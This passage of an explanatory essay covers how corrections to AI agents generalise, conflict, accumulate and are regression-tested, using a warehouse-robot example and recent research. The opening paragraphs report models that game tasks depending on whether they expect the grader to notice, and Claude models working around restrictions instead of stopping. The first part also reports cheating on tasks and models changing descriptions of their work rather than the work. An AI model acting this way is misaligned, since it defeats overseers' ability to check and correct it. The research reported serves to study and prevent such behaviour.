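A correction can also leave a fault in place in situations that the tests don't include. Domingues and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some common interventions against emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave in certain contexts. A model's expectations about being checked may be one such context. According to *Why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.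 A correction that penalizes only the shortcuts a grader catches could therefore teach a model to take shortcuts when it expects the grader to miss them.

Limits on what an agent may do can have a similar result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases from tests and everyday work in which Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

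### Corrections that carried over as intended

Some narrow corrections work as intended. C3PO applied most of its corrections to new prompts while changing little else. Domingues and colleagues' control models learned from good answers in one subject and did not start to misbehave in others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can evidently reduce a fault across many situations, but comparing whole models doesn't show what any single correction contributed.

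The successful experiments differ from the failures mainly in which interpretations their training examples allow. C3PO's data include both cases where a correction applies and cases where it doesn't. The two hundred right-leaning economics answers include only the first kind, so they fit "answer economics questions this way" and "be a conservative" equally well. The educational framing of insecure code may have worked similarly, by giving the model an innocent explanation for the examples. Engineers could likewise include a correction's reason in the training data, although Dubiński and colleagues' result means they should also test the model in contexts where that reason is absent.

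The effects of good examples can spread too. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on accurate food-safety answers, it became less credulous about every other subject they tested. On fashion, its score for credulous or wellness-style answers fell from 0.25 to 0.08. Most people would welcome that, but whether it counts as success depends on whether the person wanted a more skeptical model or only better food-safety advice.

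The other difference is what the training signal measures. Google's penalty applied to the model's description of its work, which the model could change without changing the work. Engineers who fine-tune the dispatcher should score the speeds in its calls to the fleet software, not its explanations, so that the explanations remain useful as evidence.

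## What happens when corrections accumulate, and how is a new one checked?

A warehouse that acts on its reviewers' remarks will soon have dozens of corrections, made by different people for different reasons. Suppose a forklift route crosses aisle 7, where the robots already keep to at most 0.5 metres per second. After a near miss, a second reviewer adds "clear the 3-metre crossing within 4 seconds". Each correction is sensible on its own, but the robots can't follow both, because clearing the crossing in time requires an average of at least 0.75 metres per second.

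### How a solver finds the conflict

Anyone can do this calculation for two rules, but to check sixty, engineers need an *SMT solver*, a program that takes logical formulas containing arithmetic and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. In this case, if x is the distance covered in 4 seconds, the speed rule gives x ≤ 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the crossing rule gives x ≥ 3, so no x satisfies both.

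*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses such solvers to catch contradictions between a language model's successive answers, and the same procedure works for corrections. It adds constraints one at a time and runs the solver after each. When the constraints can't all be satisfied, the solver can return an *unsat core*, a subset that is already contradictory. Here the core would contain the two rules and the width of the crossing, so repainting the crossing as 2 metres wide would also resolve the conflict.

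Some conflicts between rules depend on what others do. A robot can obey both "stop when a person is within a metre" and "clear the crossing within 4 seconds" until someone steps in front of it. Engineers must therefore check that the rules are *realizable*, meaning the agent has a strategy that meets them all whatever its surroundings do within the assumed limits. The check treats the agent and its surroundings as players in a game, like the one used to build a shield. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a tool that also finds conflicts confined to particular situations and identifies the rules involved. In its example, a patient changes their consent while a system is tracking their vital signs outdoors, so that one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it.

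### Ranking, relaxing or asking

If nobody resolves the conflict in advance, the robot may stop in the middle of the crossing. Wu and Lyu (2026) explain in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* that when rules conflict, a controller that treats them all as hard constraints finds no permitted plan and stands still. They cite reports of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

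The simplest remedy is to rank the rules. If the speed limit comes first, the robot takes 6 seconds to cross. Wu and Lyu object that a fixed order can't adapt to circumstances. The speed limit may matter more when someone is at the side door, and the crossing time may matter more when a forklift is coming.

Their own method relaxes rules as little as possible. Engineers first mark some rules as non-negotiable. Each remaining rule gets an allowance δ for how far the robot may break it, and the solver minimizes the sum of the allowances. A sum of zero means the rules were compatible.

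The result depends on the units. With speed in metres per second and time in seconds, the penalty is 0.25 for breaking the speed limit and 2 for taking 6 seconds, so the robot speeds. With speed in centimetres per second, the penalty for breaking the speed limit is 25, so the robot crosses slowly instead. Someone has to choose the units deliberately, because they act as a hidden ranking. Wu and Lyu add a second stage that compares the consequences of different relaxations, such as the risk to each nearby person or vehicle, and keeps only those options that no other option beats on every measure.

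*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, relaxes task requirements but not safety requirements. That wouldn't resolve the conflict at the crossing, where both rules exist for safety.

Asking the reviewers is better here, because their reasons may be compatible even though their limits aren't. The first reviewer wanted the robot to be able to stop within half a metre of the side door. At 0.75 metres per second it stops within 28 centimetres, so both reviewers might accept that speed through the crossing and 0.5 in the rest of the aisle. A solver couldn't find this compromise, because the formulas contain only the limits, not the reasons for them. TellOnce can record such an exception once a user states it, while ReachECO can solve its constraints jointly but can't revise them.

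### Safe but stuck

Prohibitions may never conflict with each other, because a robot can obey rules such as "no speeding in aisle 7", "no loaded robots in aisle 8" and "keep out of aisle 9 during shift changes" by staying parked. But together these rules could leave a robot no permitted route for delivering its bin to the packing tables on time. A solver that checks only the prohibitions would not detect this problem.

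Software for tool-using agents can have the same problem. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine restrictions so that an agent may use a tool only if every applicable policy permits it. Adding a policy can therefore only shrink the set of permitted actions. Their system intervened on 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

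Detecting a stuck agent also requires rules about what it has to achieve, such as "every bin eventually arrives". *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from both kinds of rules. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic with specifications of the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". Because of the restriction, a shield can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

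One of their test cases is a pump in a mine, with two guarantees:

- if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step;
- if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

These are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the shield has no permitted action left. The method, RepairRL, then pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

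1. Weaken the violated assumption so that it allows what has just happened.
2. Check whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, compute a new shield.
3. If not, find a way in which the environment could force a violation, and weaken the guarantees until it no longer can.
4. Compute a new shield from the result.

For the mine, the first guarantee becomes "if the water is high *and there is no methane*, the pump runs". A person chose which guarantee to weaken, judging that pumping in methane is the greater danger.

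Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and allows the observed event. The shield then keeps the goals achievable but doesn't force the agent to pursue them. Goals may also need their own assumptions. For example, the goal "high water eventually clears" is impossible if the methane never leaves, so the researchers had to assume that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. No finite record can disprove that assumption, so the software can only warn that such a period is overdue.

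The table shows the results when high water and methane could coincide, which never happened in training. A reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Success under the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, original shield | 0% | −747 |
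| Learning agent, RepairRL | 100% | −765 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1% | −780 |

RepairRL gave up little reward compared with the original shield and did much better than the fixed controller that also obeyed the rules.

The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. Partway through a dive, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. Shields based on the old assumption almost always failed. RepairRL dropped two rescue goals that had become impossible and never ran out of oxygen. It earned an average reward of 59, compared with 20 for constrained policy optimization, which stayed safe by being very cautious. A shield built in advance from the repaired rules earned 76, though the results varied widely between runs.

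*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) drops the fewest guarantees needed to make the rest realizable, but these aren't always the least important. It could drop one rule that protects people to keep two about rattling pallets. The dropped or weakened guarantee could be a reviewer's correction, so engineers need to mark the corrections that the software may not change.

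### Edits that pile up in a model's weights

Corrections stored in a model's weights can interfere with each other even when they don't contradict each other. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 factual edits to several language models, one at a time. On LLaMA3, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. New edits stopped working, and the model lost general language ability. When the team applied all 10,000 edits together, the model kept working, so the number of edits alone doesn't explain the failure.

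In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is made without regard to earlier ones, but at most logarithmically if each edit also preserves the earlier ones. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits multiplies the first bound by ten and the second by about 1.3. Liu and colleagues' own method keeps running totals from past edits, so that after every step the weights equal those from one joint edit of the original model. Its bound stays constant, provided the individual edits stay limited in size. The match with a joint edit is exact only if the edits to different layers don't affect one another.

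With this method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer in 98.8% of cases after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. When the questions were reworded, however, it gave the new answer in 54.4% of cases after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000, so many of the edits were narrow from the start.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that AlphaEdit collapsed later, after 8,000 edits, possibly because they applied edits in groups of 100. They trace the damage to repeated edits gradually rotating a few strong directions in each weight matrix that carry much of the model's general ability. Their remedy removes the part of each edit that would affect these directions, and the edited models kept 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits.

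With MEMIT, performance held steady for about 1,000 edits but had almost completely collapsed by 2,000, so good performance over the first few hundred edits is weak evidence that the next thousand will go well. However, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that early edits can make later ones more stable with a particular kind of normalization.

A single warehouse may never make 2,000 corrections, and these experiments changed a model's facts rather than its behavior. Still, they support an easy precaution: keeping the original model and a list of all corrections, and reapplying all the corrections together to that model whenever the list changes.

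### Instructions that pile up in a prompt

Written instructions don't change the model's weights, but the more there are, the less reliably the model follows each one. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on random lists drawn from 22 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required heading.

| Share of instructions followed | 1 in the prompt | 5 | 16 | 20 |
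|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Part of this decline is unavoidable. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words", and a random list of 20 instructions contains about 12 of these pairs. But the models also failed unusually often on about 12% of the pairs they could have satisfied, and they gave no warning when they dropped an instruction.

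Anand and Chattaraj then had a language model group the instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. This raised compliance by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini, but made no clear difference for Claude.

Longer lists of corrections are harder to follow even when the corrections don't contradict each other. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys earlier measurements. In a 2025 test of 20 models, each instruction was to include a given word in a report, and the best model followed 68% of 500 instructions. In a later study of five models, almost every answer broke at least one rule once the list reached 80.

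Local corrections may fare better than these results suggest, because each applies to only part of the work. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing documents in which each constraint applied to one named section. It measured how well a model still met the constraints in the first section as constraints were added to others. At each step up in load, the score fell by 1.5% or less for the strongest models analyzed and by 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. When every constraint covered the whole document, no model scored above 0.85 out of 1, even with far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 with section constraints and 0.71 with whole-document ones. The prompts stated which section each constraint belonged to, so a warehouse should store "aisle 7" with the speed limit rather than leave the dispatcher to work out where the limit applies.

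### Checking a new correction

Before a new correction takes effect, engineers can run a solver over the written rules and then test the agent in three stages.

1. *Replay old cases.* These should include every situation that led to an earlier correction and a sample of those the agent always handled well. Comparing the old and new versions gives the repair and regression rates.
2. *Test near the edge of the scope.* For the aisle, that means approaching from both ends, with a pallet that overhangs the border, and driving through aisle 8. A robot 3 metres from the aisle should still be doing 2 metres per second.
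3. *Look for new faults.* Engineers run deliveries that nobody has tested before and log quantities that nobody complained about, such as traffic in neighbouring aisles.

Code should do the grading where it can. Kutomanov cites a study in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model found that 66% of the answers followed all ten, but a program found only 21%.

A clean result in the first stage still leaves room for regressions. If the true regression rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence:

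p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

As with the 300 clean crossings earlier, 300 tests without a regression are consistent with a regression rate of up to 1%. One regression in the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and the engineers would need about 470 tests with only one regression to bring it back to 1%.

The bound applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 15 of the 300 deliveries go through aisle 7, the regression rate there could still be as high as 18%, so engineers who care about that aisle have to test it separately. The runs also need to be independent, since 300 replays of one crossing on the same dry floor provide little more evidence than one. Even the 1,000 clean runs of the car controller that ReachECO later repaired only bound its failure rate at 0.3%.

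Small losses also add up. If each of 20 corrections breaks a different 1% of the cases that still worked, the agent loses 18% of the cases that originally worked, even though every correction passed its own test. Each new version should therefore be tested on the cases the original agent handled correctly, as well as those its immediate predecessor did. The chance that at least one test gives false assurance also grows with the number of corrections. To keep that chance below 5% across all 20, each correction needs about 600 tests without a failure instead of 300.

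### The price of allowing no regressions

A team might reject any fix that causes even one regression. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried this at Fujitsu, as described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. They had 10,186 images and a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes, and they wanted to fix its errors on particular kinds of picture, such as partly hidden cars. Their method picks out weights that strongly affect the failures but not the successes, then searches for better values. They tried 66 settings, with ten runs each.

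The researchers could keep overall accuracy from falling, but preserving every individual success was much harder. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the number of repairs dropped to about zero or one. Some settings left the model's weights almost unchanged. Emphasizing preservation more reduced both regressions and repairs.

Checking more successes during the search didn't help either. Doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 images led to more regressions, probably because each image then counted for half as much in the score. Nakagawa and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee there will be no regressions on unseen images.

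This result concerns repairs that change weights shared by all inputs. A shield or a patch confined to one region avoids much of the trade-off. When engineers must change shared weights, they could forbid regressions in a short list of critical cases, such as stopping for a person, and accept a small, measured rate of regressions elsewhere.

Finding the smallest repair is hard even without a neural network. In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023) study games on a finite map of states, where a player has to reach a goal whatever the opponent does. Working backward from the goal finds a winning strategy quickly, but finding the fewest changes that turn a given losing strategy into a winning one is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They give one algorithm that always finds the minimum but can take exponential time, and another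 that runs in polynomial time. Kresse and colleagues cite this result to explain why ReachECO finds a small repair that isn't always the smallest.
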